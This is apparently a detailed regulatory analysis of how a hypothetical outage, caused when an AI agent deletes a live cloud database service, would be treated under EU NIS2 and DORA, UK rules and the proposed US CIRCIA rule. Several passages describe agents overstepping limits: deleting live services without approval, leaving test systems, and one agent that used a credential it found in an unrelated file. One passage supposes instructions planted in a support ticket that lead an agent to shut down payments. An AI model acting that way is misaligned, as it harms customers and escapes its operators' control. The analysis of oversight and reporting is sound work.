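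The argument for the regional reading is based on how cloud services work and what the rule is for. Customers choose a region, build their systems there, and can't simply switch to another when it fails. For those customers the service was completely unavailable in any ordinary sense, and the preamble measures complete unavailability from the moment a service is "fully unavailable to users". The EU-wide reading also has an odd result for the largest providers. Because they divide their services into regions so that everything does not fail at once, they would almost never have to report an outage under the 30-minute limit. A region could be down for a day without a report if it held fewer than 5% of EU users and the provider's losses were small.

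A supervisor could defend either reading, and a cautious provider should report. An early warning takes little work, and under the directive, notifying does not in itself increase liability. A provider that still decides the incident is not significant can notify voluntarily.

### How firm are the 4% and the €400,000?

Five per cent of 1.5 million users is 75,000, so the outage was 15,000 users short of the limit if only accounts are counted. (The alternative limit of 1 million users matters only for services with more than 20 million EU users, where 5% would be a larger number.) But the provider must count customers with a contract and also people and companies "associated with business customers" that use its systems or services accessible through them. A business customer's employees clearly count if they use the database. It is less clear whether the bank's 150,000 affected clients count,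 because they use the database only through the bank's app.

If the 60,000 affected users are account holders, and the bank is only one of them, whether their clients also count as users could decide the case. If clients count, and each affected account has an average of 17 who rely on the service, the outage affected 1.02 million people. That is over the limit however many users the service has in total. On that reading, providers would have to report most sizeable regional failures, which may be more than the Commission intended. However, under the preamble, a provider that can't calculate the number should use its estimate of the possible maximum. A provider that relies on the 4% should therefore be able to show whom it counted.

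The financial figure is also uncertain. The provider must include overtime, contractual penalties, customer compensation, lost revenue and fees for lawyers and forensic specialists. It leaves out fines, insurance premiums and the cost of later improvements, such as a new approval system for the agent. If the €400,000 is an early estimate that omits compensation, a large claim from the bank could take the total past €500,000.

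The limit also covers an incident that was *capable* of causing such a loss. At about €133,000 an hour, the test outage would have reached €500,000 after three hours and 45 minutes, only 45 minutes longer than it lasted. An engineer one hour into the outage, with the live service deleted and the recovery unfinished, might well have concluded that the loss could exceed the limit. The preamble bases the duty to report on what an incident *could* cause according to the provider's "initial assessment", which favours reporting. Almost any outage could have lasted longer, though, so the limit would exclude very little if "capable" covered every imaginable loss. A provider could reasonably argue that a larger loss was never likely if it had recently tested its recovery procedure and knew that it took three hours, but not if it was improvising.

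### Scheduled maintenance

Scheduled interruptions, and the "planned consequences" of scheduled maintenance, are never significant incidents. This exception covers, for example, a provider that tells customers the database will be down from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. and then takes it down for that hour. A provider might try to use the exception if the agent was doing routine maintenance at the time. In the test outage, that argument should fail even if the maintenance was scheduled, because nobody planned for the agent to delete the live service.

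The exception for scheduled maintenance would be harder to apply if the agent could schedule maintenance itself. An agent might decide that a service needs rebuilding, open a maintenance window and start work a minute later. The provider could then say that the interruption was both scheduled and planned. A supervisor should probably reject that argument, because a schedule that neither customers nor staff have seen does not prepare them for the interruption. However, the regulation does not set a minimum notice period.

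### A second outage within six months

Under the regulation's recurrence rule, a provider must treat incidents that are not significant individually as a single significant incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have "the same apparent root cause" and together exceed the financial limit.

Suppose the provider decides that the test outage was not significant. Four months later, the same agent rebuilds another live database service and causes a €150,000 loss. Each outage cost less than €500,000, but together they cost €550,000. If they have the same apparent root cause, the provider must report them regardless of what "completely unavailable" means.

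Whether two outages have the same apparent cause depends on how the provider describes them. If it describes both as "an agent had rights to delete live services without approval", the causes match. If it records the first as "access rights set too broadly on the database" and the second as "wrong recovery procedure selected", they look unrelated. Both the broad and the narrow descriptions might be true, and a provider that would rather not report has a reason to choose the narrow ones. The word "apparent" helps the supervisor a little, because it suggests that the causes need only look the same on the available evidence. According to the preamble, the rule is meant to detect weaknesses in how a company manages risk, which also favours grouping outages by the missing control rather than by the particular command.

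This rule adds together only the financial losses from separate outages. Ten outages that each affected 4% of users for an hour would not become reportable if their combined cost stayed under €500,000. To apply the rule, a provider must record the cost and cause of incidents too small to report. For outages involving agents, the record should include which agent acted and what rights it had. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether two outages had the same cause.

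### Data centres and domain name services

The same length of outage can be reportable at one kind of operator and not at another.

| Provider | Complete failure | Partial failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Over 30 minutes | Over 5% of EU users or 1 million, for over an hour |
| Data centre | Any length | Over an hour, any number of users |
| Domain name service | Over 30 minutes | Average response slower than 10 seconds for over an hour |

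Data centres have by far the strictest rule. If an agent that manages power or cooling shuts down every server in a building for five minutes, the data-centre operator must report it, even if the building has only a handful of customers. The operator must also report a shutdown that affects one hall for more than an hour. A data centre would therefore have to report a three-hour failure like the test outage, whether it was complete or partial. Owning the building doesn't bring the cloud provider under this rule, because the agent in the test outage deleted a database service and left the power, cooling and connections working.

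The rule for domain name services has no minimum share of users either. One provision fits mistakes by agents quite well, because it requires a provider to report any incident that compromises the accuracy of its customers' domain name records. The exception is for errors caused by misconfiguration that affect fewer than 1,000 names and no more than 1% of those the provider manages. An agent that entered the wrong address for 200 names out of 100,000 would fall within the exception. If it did so for 2,000 names, the provider would have to report the incident even if an engineer corrected the records within minutes.

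### When the reports are due

The 24-hour limit for the early warning and the 72-hour limit for the fuller notification both run from the moment the provider becomes aware of a significant incident. According to the regulation's preamble, the provider is aware once it has made a prompt initial assessment and has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred. It doesn't need to know the cause, so a provider still working out whether the agent or an engineer deleted the database can't delay the early warning for that reason.

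Suppose the agent deletes the service at 10:00 on Monday, March 1, 2027, and by 11:00 the provider is reasonably certain that the incident is significant. The early warning is due by 11:00 on Tuesday and the notification by 11:00 on Thursday, March 4. If the provider sends the notification that Thursday, the final report is due by April 4, a month later. The authority can ask for an update in between. If the incident is still ongoing when the final report is due, the provider sends a progress report then and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

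The database was working again at 13:00 on Monday, so even an early warning sent on time might have arrived 22 hours after the outage ended. The warning could still help other operators that run the same agent, but only if it mentioned the agent.

Under the recurrence rule, the reporting period may start much later, because the provider becomes aware of the combined incident only when it can see that the two outages share a cause and that their total cost exceeds the limit. This might take weeks if customers are slow to claim compensation.

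### Would the report name the agent?

The provider's report might reveal that an AI agent was involved, but NIS2 doesn't require it to. In the early warning, the provider could accurately say that it did not suspect a malicious act, without mentioning the agent. The 72-hour notification must also include any available "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that an intruder leaves behind, but there would be none to report because there was no intruder.

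The final report is more likely to reveal the agent's role, because it must include a "detailed description", and a candid one would presumably mention that an AI agent issued the command. But the provider could still blame excessive access rights and leave the agent out, and a supervisor would have no particular reason to ask.

Statistics based on the standard root cause categories could not show how many outages AI agents had caused. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity Incident Taxonomy* (2018), written for the law that NIS2 replaced, sorts root causes into system failures, natural phenomena, human errors, malicious actions and third-party failures. A provider that thinks of the agent as software would choose "system failure". One that blamed the person who set the permissions, as Amazon did over Cost Explorer, would choose "human error", and one that had bought the agent from another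 company could choose "third-party failure". All three choices are defensible, so providers could report identical outages under different categories. The *CIRAS 2 incident reporting guideline*, which explains the reporting tool of ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, also lists a root cause category among the details to report, along with whether the incident is recurrent.

On May 26, 2026, national governments, the Commission and ENISA agreed on common templates for NIS2 incident reports (European Commission, *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting*, 2026). The Commission plans to make them mandatory in every member state. In mid-2026, Ropes & Gray thought it was still unclear how much detail the templates would require, and whether they would only standardise existing questions or add new ones. The templates could include a question about AI agents without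 any change to the directive, because the Commission already has the power to specify what information a notification must contain.

### Proposed changes in the EU

The main proposal for changing NIS2 reporting is the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission put forward in 2025. It would add an Article 23a to NIS2, creating a single EU entry point for incident reports, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. Operators would file reports on a portal run by ENISA, which would pass them to the right national authorities. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the existing triggers, contents and deadlines for NIS2 reports would stay the same. The portal would therefore make the test outage easier to report but would not change whether it has to be reported.

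The portal would also take reports under the EU's data protection law, its directive on critical entities, and DORA. The telecoms company Telefónica notes in *Regulatory Simplification* that the proposal does not yet include AI incident reporting. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), wants the final law to add reports under the AI Act. If legislators leave them out, an operator with duties under both NIS2 and the AI Act would have to report the same outage through separate channels, and the cybersecurity authority and the AI authority might each see only part of what happened.

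None of this is law yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. ENISA would also have to build the portal, which was the subject of a second technical workshop in February 2026, according to a Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Until the portal is running, operators will have to use the national ones.

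### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

NIS2 does not apply in the UK, where Parliament is close to finishing a bill with a similar structure. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24 and the bill returns to the Lords on December 7. The bill would require regulated organisations to send their sector's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours.

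The bill also covers significant incidents that affect a system's security but have not yet disrupted a service. This could matter for agents, because an operator that discovers an agent has been changing access rights on live systems for a week may have a security problem well before it has an outage. After filing the full report, digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres would also have to identify and notify the customers the incident had probably harmed. In the test outage, the provider would then notify the bank directly, but might not say that an agent was responsible.

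The UK government has gone further than the EU in one respect, by proposing an AI-specific change to its cybersecurity bill. On October 19 it tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how "AI cyber security incidents" occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry. If that legislation defines "AI cyber security incidents" as attacks that use or target AI, the test outage would not count, because there was no attacker. If the definition includes failures that an operator's own agent causes with valid credentials, UK regulators would have a basis for asking the question that NIS2 leaves out.

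## Checking the outage against EU rules for finance (DORA)

The bank would have to report the test outage. DORA, which the European Union adopted in 2022, has applied to financial companies since January 2025. It requires a report when an incident affects a critical service and exceeds at least two of six limits. The outage exceeds two of them because it cut off payments for 150,000 clients for two and a half hours. The bank would have difficulty explaining the failure because it happened inside another company.

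### Why an agent's error is an ICT-related incident

DORA defines an incident related to information and communication technology (ICT) as one event or several linked events, "unplanned by the financial entity", that compromise the security of computer systems and harm data or services. It takes its definition of security from NIS2, where security includes keeping services available, so an outage can qualify even if nobody broke in. DORA also defines a cyber-attack as a malicious ICT-related incident, which implies that an incident does not have to be malicious.

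The agent was working on the cloud provider's systems, but the definition isn't limited to events that compromise the bank's own systems. A "major" incident is one that badly affects systems supporting the bank's critical functions, and the database supported those functions. The deletion also counts as unplanned, even though the agent meant to delete the service, because the bank didn't plan it.

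Whether the outage was "unplanned" could be more open to argument if the agent belonged to the bank and one of its engineers had clicked Approve, but the bank would still have a weak case for calling it planned. The engineer would have approved a command, not the loss of payments, and would presumably have expected the command to fix something.

### Is the incident major?

A bank has to report only *major* incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets a two-step test for identifying them.

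To be reportable, the incident must affect a critical service, meaning a system that supports a critical or important function, or a financial service that needs authorisation or that regulators supervise. Successful malicious access to the company's systems also meets this condition. A function is critical or important if its failure would materially damage the company's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with its licence. Payments easily qualify. If the agent had taken down the bank's room-booking system instead, the bank would not have to report the outage, however long it lasted.

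The incident must then either involve malicious, unauthorised access that could lead to data losses, or pass at least two of the limits below.

| Criterion | Limit | Does the bank pass it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | Over 10% of clients using the service; over 100,000 clients; over 30% of financial counterparts; over 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterpart of particular importance | Yes: 150,000 clients (12%) |
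| Duration and downtime | Incident lasts over 24 hours, or over 2 hours' downtime for ICT services supporting critical functions | Yes: 2.5 hours |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; actual or likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; or actual or likely loss of clients that materially affects the business | Very probably |
| Geographical spread | Impact in two or more member states | Depends on where its clients are |
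| Data losses | Any effect on data that harms business objectives or compliance | Arguable |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses over €100,000, or likely to exceed it | Probably |

Only one condition in each row has to be met. The bank meets the client condition in the first row, but probably not the transaction condition. If payments were spread evenly over the day, about 10% would fall within two and a half hours, and 12% of clients would account for 12% of those, or roughly 1.3% of the day's payments.

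The "data losses" row also covers data that is temporarily inaccessible. The agent destroyed none of the bank's data, but the bank could not reach some of it for hours, and it is hard to argue that being unable to make payments did not harm its business objectives. On that reading, most serious database outages would exceed both this limit and the one for downtime, so a single failure would count twice. A bank might reply that the regulation lists data losses separately from downtime, which suggests that downtime alone should not count as data loss.

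DORA's economic limit is €100,000, a fifth of the €500,000 that applies to cloud providers under NIS2. With 150,000 clients affected, the bank reaches it if the outage costs 67 cents per client. The bank counts much the same costs as a cloud provider does under NIS2, and it can't subtract money it recovers from its provider.

### Changing one fact

The bank's duty to report rests on two limits, so a small change can put it in doubt.

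| What changes | Limits clearly passed | Must the bank report? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Clients, downtime | Yes |
| Payments are down for 90 minutes | Clients | Only if it passes one more |
| Payments are down for 90 minutes, and delayed ones take another 40 to clear | Clients, downtime | Yes |
| The outage affects 90,000 clients (7.2%) | Downtime | Only if it passes one more |
| An attacker breaks into the payment system and could take data | Malicious access | Yes, however short the outage |

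The bank would probably still have to report a 90-minute outage. One news story could pass the reputation limit, although the bank must also consider how visible the incident was. Repeated complaints from different clients would also pass it, and some of the 150,000 people unable to pay would almost certainly complain.

The downtime may also be longer than it looks. The bank must count partial unavailability, and if the failure delays payments after the system recovers, it must count until the last delayed payment goes through. That is why the third case comes to 130 minutes.

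The rule is harder to apply if the bank switches to a backup after 90 minutes while the provider's database stays down for three hours. The two-hour limit applies to "ICT services that support critical functions", which could mean the database, but downtime counts only while the service is unavailable to its users. The downtime is three hours if the bank's own systems count as users of the database, and 90 minutes if only the payment service matters. The second reading seems more sensible, because under the first a good backup would not reduce the bank's downtime for this criterion.

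DORA's threshold for reporting is the same for all accidental outages, whatever their cause, but much lower for attacks. Suppose the bank ran its own agent, and an attacker planted instructions in a support ticket that made the agent shut down the payment system. The attacker never logged in, and the agent's credentials were valid. If a supervisor regards manipulating the agent as unauthorised access, and that access could have led to data losses, the bank must report even a five-minute outage. Otherwise, the bank must report the outage only if it meets the ordinary thresholds.

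### Recurring incidents

Like NIS2, DORA requires a bank to report smaller incidents as one if they share an apparent root cause and happen within six months. The bank must check for such linked incidents every month. The rule doesn't apply to the smallest companies, or to certain others that DORA puts under a simplified regime.

NIS2's version of this rule adds together only financial losses, whereas DORA's applies the whole test to the incidents combined. Suppose an agent causes two outages four months apart, each stopping payments for 70 minutes and affecting a different 60,000 clients. Neither outage passes the limit for clients or downtime, but together they total 140 minutes and 120,000 clients, which passes both. The regulation doesn't specify how to combine the figures, or whether a client affected twice counts twice.

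The bank may not be able to tell that the outages had the same cause. If the agent belongs to the cloud provider, the bank may know only that the database failed in March and again in July, and it depends on the provider's descriptions to link the two failures.

### Deadlines

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for three reports:

- an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it;
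- an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification, with an update once normal service has returned;
- a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

If the bank realises only after the first 24 hours that an incident is major, it has four hours from then to report it. If it can't meet a deadline, it must tell the authority before the deadline passes and explain why.

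Suppose the agent deletes the database at 10:00 on Monday, March 1, 2027, and the bank's payments start failing at 10:30. The bank notices at once. At 12:30 the downtime passes two hours and the bank classifies the incident as major, so the initial notification is due by 16:30. If the bank files it at 16:00, the intermediate report is due by 16:00 on Thursday. If the bank files that report on Thursday, the final report is due on April 4, a Sunday. Banks get a weekend extension only for the final report, so the bank can file it by noon on Monday.

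The bank's initial notification is due 18.5 hours before the provider's early warning in the NIS2 example, although the bank knows much less about the cause. The notification must include information about the incident's origin only "where available", so the bank can say that its cloud database failed and that it doesn't know why. The final report must give the root causes, and the bank depends on the provider for those.

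### Who reports, and who knows the cause

DORA covers ICT providers, but its reporting duty applies only to "financial entities", which don't include them. The bank remains fully responsible for its obligations even when it outsources the work. A large bank supervised by the European Central Bank reports to its national authority, which forwards the report to the ECB. The bank must also tell its clients promptly if the incident affects their financial interests.

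A bank can pay a supplier to file its reports, but the bank stays responsible for them. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), a provider can also, under certain conditions, file one combined report for all the companies affected by a failure. This would make sense in the test outage, because the provider has the agent's logs and the banks do not. But the provider would then be describing its own failure, and each bank would be responsible for a description it couldn't easily check.

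Otherwise, the bank has to get the facts through its contract. Under DORA, every contract for ICT services must require the provider to cooperate fully with the bank's regulators and to help when an incident affects the service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical function, the provider must also tell the bank about anything that could materially affect its ability to deliver the service. The bank and its regulator must have the right to inspect the provider and copy relevant documents.

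A regulator that suspected an AI agent was involved could use these rights to ask for the commands it ran, but none of them requires the provider to volunteer that an agent was involved. The provider might meet its duty of "assistance" by restoring the database and sending a two-line explanation that attributes the outage to a configuration error. It can also propose other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect its other customers' rights, and a cloud company with 60,000 affected users would probably do so. A bank could use its contract to require the provider to say after every incident whether an AI agent carried out a change and who approved it, though a small bank may not have the bargaining power to get that from a large cloud company.

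### Oversight of critical providers

DORA also lets EU authorities supervise some providers directly. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, markets and insurance, designate providers as critical if many financial companies rely on them and could not easily replace them. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that the first 19 designations, in November 2025, included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. PwC Legal's list also includes data-centre companies such as Equinix. Each critical provider has one of the three authorities as its "Lead Overseer".

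The Lead Overseer's powers clearly cover an agent's failure inside a designated provider. It can demand documents, inspect premises and interview staff who agree to it. Advisera's *CDR 2025-295 Article 2* lists the information it can request, including descriptions of major incidents that affected EU financial companies, the controls on changes to systems, and extracts from monitoring and production systems. In the test outage, that would cover the log of the agent's commands and the rules on what the agent could do without approval. Much of this also applies to subcontractors, which could include the agent's developer if the provider had bought the agent from another company.

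But the provider supplies all this to the Lead Overseer "upon its request". The oversight rules don't require the provider to report an outage to the Lead Overseer as soon as it happens, so the Lead Overseer must first learn of the failure and suspect that it is worth examining. It would probably hear of a large outage through the banks, because national authorities pass the banks' reports to the European Supervisory Authorities. If ten banks reported that the same database had failed on the same morning, someone would presumably ask the provider why. A small outage, or one that the banks attributed to a "configuration error", might prompt no questions.

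The Lead Overseer also has more power to obtain information than to change what a provider does. If a provider withholds documents or resists an inspection, the Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day. If the Lead Overseer recommended that a person approve every deletion of a live service, the provider would have 60 days to agree or explain its refusal, and it would not face these penalties for refusing. The Lead Overseer could publicise an inadequate explanation. As a last resort, national regulators could order banks to stop using the service, but they would be very reluctant to do so if the banks had no alternative provider.

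If the test provider is not a designated company, it faces none of this oversight. A bank's in-house technology company can't be designated, so if it ran the agent, supervisors would have to work through the bank.

### What financial companies reported in 2025

Financial companies reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, the first year of DORA reporting, according to the European Supervisory Authorities. More than 60% came from banks and other credit institutions, and another 16% from payment firms. Failures at third parties caused 29% of the incidents, while 10% were cybersecurity incidents. A rule limited to attacks would therefore have missed most of the incidents reported.

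The figures count reports, and one fault can produce dozens of them when many small banks share a supplier, so 980 reports may represent far fewer failures. "Third party" here covers other financial companies and infrastructure operators as well as technology suppliers. The total leaves out about 15% of the incidents that companies notified regulators about, because their final reports had not arrived by February 5, 2026.

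As with the standard categories for NIS2 reports, the broad root causes in these figures don't show how many outages AI agents caused.

Most of the incidents were fairly small. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and only 30 affected more than a million transactions. One reason is probably that the 10% limit is a share of the firm's own clients, so a firm with 4,000 clients passes it when 401 of them lose service. Other incidents may have qualified without passing the client limit. The test outage, with 150,000 clients affected, would be much larger than the typical reported incident.

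The cost figures are less reliable. Companies reported costs of zero or under €1,000 for about half of the incidents. They are supposed to include the cost of staff time, but the authorities suspect that some didn't. If so, some companies may also have wrongly concluded that they were under the €100,000 limit.

The authorities plan to link incident reports more closely to the registers companies keep of their technology contracts. This would help them identify failures that began at a critical provider, and make the Lead Overseer more likely to notice a pattern across several banks.

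### The UK's rules for finance

The UK will apply a vaguer test to banks than the EU does, but it already requires more of critical providers.

New UK rules for banks and other financial firms take effect on March 18, 2027, and firms follow older ones until then. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England have agreed on one definition of an incident and one portal for reports. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) defines an incident as an event that disrupts a service to an outside user or affects that user's data. A routine update can count as an incident only if it goes wrong. The definition therefore covers an AI agent's mistake, although firms don't have to report near misses under these rules.

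The FCA rejected numerical limits because it thought they would become too complicated for firms of such different sizes. Instead, a firm must report an incident if it reasonably believes that the incident poses a risk of "intolerable" harm from which consumers can't easily recover, or a risk to the soundness of firms or to market stability and confidence.

If the test outage hit a UK bank after the rules took effect, it would be less clear than under DORA whether the bank had to report it. Most of the 150,000 clients could pay later that afternoon, which doesn't seem intolerable, but the delay might be for someone due to complete a house purchase. A cautious bank would report the outage, while another might reasonably decide it didn't need to. Leaving the decision to firms' judgement spares regulators many trivial reports but makes it harder to compare reports between firms.

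For cloud companies, the UK rules are stricter than DORA. The Treasury's first four "critical third parties" are AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and regulators began overseeing them on July 13, 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Under the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties Instrument 2024* (2024), these companies must themselves report serious disruption to regulators and affected firms as soon as practicable. The first report must give the cause if they know it. According to BCI's *UK financial regulators refine operational resilience rules for critical third parties*, the UK regulators decided against using DORA's definition of an incident, partly because DORA is aimed at financial companies and not their suppliers.

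If one of those four companies ran the database in the test outage, UK regulators would hear directly from the company that had the agent's logs. But the duty covers only "systemic" services, whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, so the company might argue that a database service in one region was not systemic.

The same rules also restrict what an agent may do. Before a critical third party changes a systemic service, it must ensure that the change is "appropriately risk-assessed, recorded, tested, verified and approved". An agent that deleted and rebuilt a live service on its own initiative would probably put the company in breach, even if the outage were too short to report. But the rule doesn't explicitly require a person to give the approval, so a company might argue that a check by a second agent is enough.

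## Checking the outage against US rules

If the test outage happened in a US region, the cloud provider would probably not have to report it to any federal regulator. The bank probably would, under a 2021 banking rule that covers accidents as well as attacks. CIRCIA, the 2022 incident-reporting act, will apply to far more organisations, but only where someone or something has acted "without lawful authority". That phrase doesn't easily fit an agent that deletes a database using permissions its operator gave it.

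### What CIRCIA covers

Once CIRCIA takes effect, operators in 16 critical infrastructure sectors will have to report serious incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would apply to any organisation in those sectors that is too big to count as a small business, and to some smaller ones in particular lines of work. Frank Balonis, of the security company Kiteworks, puts the total at about 316,000, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

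The rule would cover the bank whatever its size, because it includes every bank that the main federal banking regulators supervise. It has no specific category for cloud providers, but a provider with 1.5 million users would almost certainly exceed the small-business limit and so be covered. The rule would also cover a provider of any size that knowingly supplies IT services to the federal government.

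An operator must report a "substantial cyber incident", which is a cyber incident that leads to at least one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the operator's systems;
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- disruption to its business, or to its ability to deliver goods or services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or private data through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider, or through the supply chain.

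The test outage very probably had the first and third effects. CISA sets no minimum duration or number of users. It contrasts a service that customers cannot reach "for an extended period of time" with the "short-term unavailability" of a business system, and leaves the cases in between to the operator's judgement. Three hours without a database would be hard to describe as a minor disruption for 60,000 customers, including a bank that couldn't process payments.

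But the effects count only if there was a "cyber incident." The proposed rule defines one as an event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," either a computer system or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the data on it. The word "actually" excludes near misses, so the provider would have had nothing to report if a reviewer had refused the agent's command.

Under the proposal, a substantial cyber incident includes any cyber incident with one of the first three effects "regardless of cause". CISA explains that this refers to the method, such as ransomware, a flood of traffic or a compromised supplier. The phrase therefore covers every kind of cyber incident, but it does not extend the rule to events without an unauthorised act, because those are not cyber incidents.

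### When the provider doesn't know the cause

An operator's duty to report can depend on how quickly it learns the cause. According to CISA, an operator that knows the cause "with certainty" must report only if the incident was "perpetrated without lawful authority". An operator that doesn't yet know the cause must report if it has a "reasonable belief" that the incident was unauthorised. CISA's reason is that it could not warn other organisations in time if operators waited for confirmation.

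The proposal first requires the operator to reasonably believe that the harm resulted from unauthorised activity, but a few sentences later it requires only a belief that the incident "may have been" unauthorised. The second test is much easier to meet. For example, engineers who find that something with valid credentials has deleted a live database can hardly rule out stolen credentials in the first hour.

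Suppose the agent deletes the service at 10:00 on a Monday, and by 11:00 the provider suspects an intruder. Its report is due by 11:00 on Thursday. At 14:00 on Monday an engineer finds the agent's log, which shows that the agent issued the command. The provider now knows the cause, so it no longer has to report. If the agent had kept no usable log, the provider might still be unsure on Thursday and would have to report. CISA would therefore tend to hear about agents' mistakes from the operators that keep the worst logs.

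Certainty is also harder to reach with an agent than with a human contractor. The log may record which command the agent ran but not why, and an attacker could have planted the instruction in a support ticket or a web page. To rule that out, the provider needs a record of what the agent read before it acted. If CISA takes "certainty" literally, a provider without such a record might have to report an outage caused by an innocent mistake.

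CIRCIA requires operators to send CISA any "substantial new or different information" about an incident they have reported. If a provider reports the outage on Monday afternoon and learns from the log on Tuesday that an agent deleted the database, that discovery would seem to qualify. This may be the most likely way for CISA to receive a mandatory report of an agent's mistake.

### Did the agent have authority?

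In the test outage, the agent's credentials allowed the deletion and there was no attacker. Once the provider is sure of this, it probably has nothing to report under CIRCIA. The case would be harder if the agent had exceeded its instructions, for example if the provider had told it to work only on test systems but its credentials also gave it access to live ones.

The best argument that this agent lacked authority is that authority comes from people, and an instruction is the most specific record of what they allowed. An office cleaner whose key opens every door still isn't authorised to go through the safe. CISA also doesn't treat technical access as enough to establish authority. Its examples of reportable incidents include deliberately taking sensitive data "for an unauthorized purpose", such as by downloading it to a flash drive, which an employee with a valid login could do. It also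 says that a gap in access controls that gives "an unauthorized employee" administrative rights could be reportable if the effects were serious enough. An agent that can change live systems because someone set its permissions too broadly is in much the same position as that employee.

The opposing argument starts from the operator's authority over its own systems. The agent is software the operator runs, not a separate person who can hold or lack legal authority, so when it deletes the wrong database it has malfunctioned, as a faulty script would. The Supreme Court took a similar view of a human user in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database, against department policy. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the main federal hacking law, because his credentials entitled him to use the database.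 That was a criminal case about different wording, so it is only a rough guide to CIRCIA.

FISMA, the law on federal agencies' own information security, offers a more direct comparison. Its definition of an incident also uses the words "without lawful authority", but a second part covers violations of "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". An agent that acts outside test systems despite an instruction to stay on them has arguably violated a security procedure. CIRCIA's definition has no such second part, although Congress had the wording available.

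The second argument is stronger, and it fits the purpose of the proposed rule, which is largely to help CISA identify attackers' methods and warn other potential victims. An operator therefore probably doesn't have to report an incident in which an agent exceeds its instructions but stays within its credentials. The point isn't settled, and none of CISA's 15 examples of incidents likely or unlikely to qualify involves an AI agent.

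The result may be different if the agent uses a credential that nobody gave it. The agent at PocketOS, the car-rental software company, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database. In such a case, the operator can't say the agent acted within its assigned rights, but it can still say that the credential and the agent were both its own and that no outsider was involved.

### The exclusion for good-faith mistakes

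CIRCIA excludes incidents "perpetrated in good faith" by an entity in response to a "specific request" from the owner or operator of the system. In one of CISA's examples, which is close to the test outage, a contractor working within its contract accidentally misconfigures a device and causes an outage. The operator doesn't have to report it. The exclusion also applies when a security test commissioned by the operator accidentally breaks something.

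Whether the exclusion covers an AI agent may depend on who runs the agent. Another company that runs it as a service is an "entity" in much the same position as the contractor. If the operator runs the agent itself, there is no obvious second entity, and it is unclear what good faith would mean for software.

The requirement of a "specific request" is also hard to apply to agents. An engineer who asks an agent to repair a database has made a request, but not for a deletion. An agent that responds to an alarm in autonomous mode is acting only on its standing settings. But nobody asked the contractor in CISA's example to misconfigure the device, so CISA evidently doesn't expect the request to describe the mistake. It might also accept a standing instruction as a request. That case would be harder to make for an agent that had been told to stay on test systems and left them, because it was not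 working within its terms.

The exclusion can also be used to argue that the definition includes accidents. If an accident by someone with permission to work on the system were never a cyber incident, Congress would not have needed to exclude some of them. "Without lawful authority" may therefore mean without authority to cause the harm. The contractor had permission to configure the device, but not to cause an outage. On this reading, every accidental outage is "without lawful authority" unless the exclusion applies, and an outage caused by an agent that broke its instructions would be reportable.

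That argument is probably too broad. Hardly anyone authorises an outage, so almost every unplanned failure would lack authority, and CISA would have had little reason to distinguish between known and unknown causes. Exclusions also sometimes repeat what a definition already implies. For example, CISA proposes an exclusion for lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant, and says it gives "further clarity" on the words "without lawful authority".

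The exclusion can also apply to the operator's customers. If a cloud provider authorises a security test that accidentally takes down its customers' systems, CISA would not require a report from the provider or from the customers. If the exclusion covered the provider's agent, the bank presumably would not have to report either.

The reporting exemption doesn't apply when an operator shuts down its own systems to contain a real attack, because the outage would not have happened without the attack. An AI agent that watches for intruders could therefore cause a reportable outage by working correctly. The same shutdown after a false alarm would probably not be reportable.

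| What the agent did | Reportable under the proposed CIRCIA rule? |
|---|---|
| Deleted a live service within its credentials (the test outage) | Probably not, once the provider knows the cause |
| Changed a live system after being told to use only test systems | Probably not |
| Used a credential it found and nobody had given it | Arguable |
| Followed instructions that an attacker had planted | Yes |
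| Shut down a service to contain a real intrusion | Yes |
| Shut down a service after a false alarm | Probably not |

All six answers assume that the outage was serious enough to meet the threshold.

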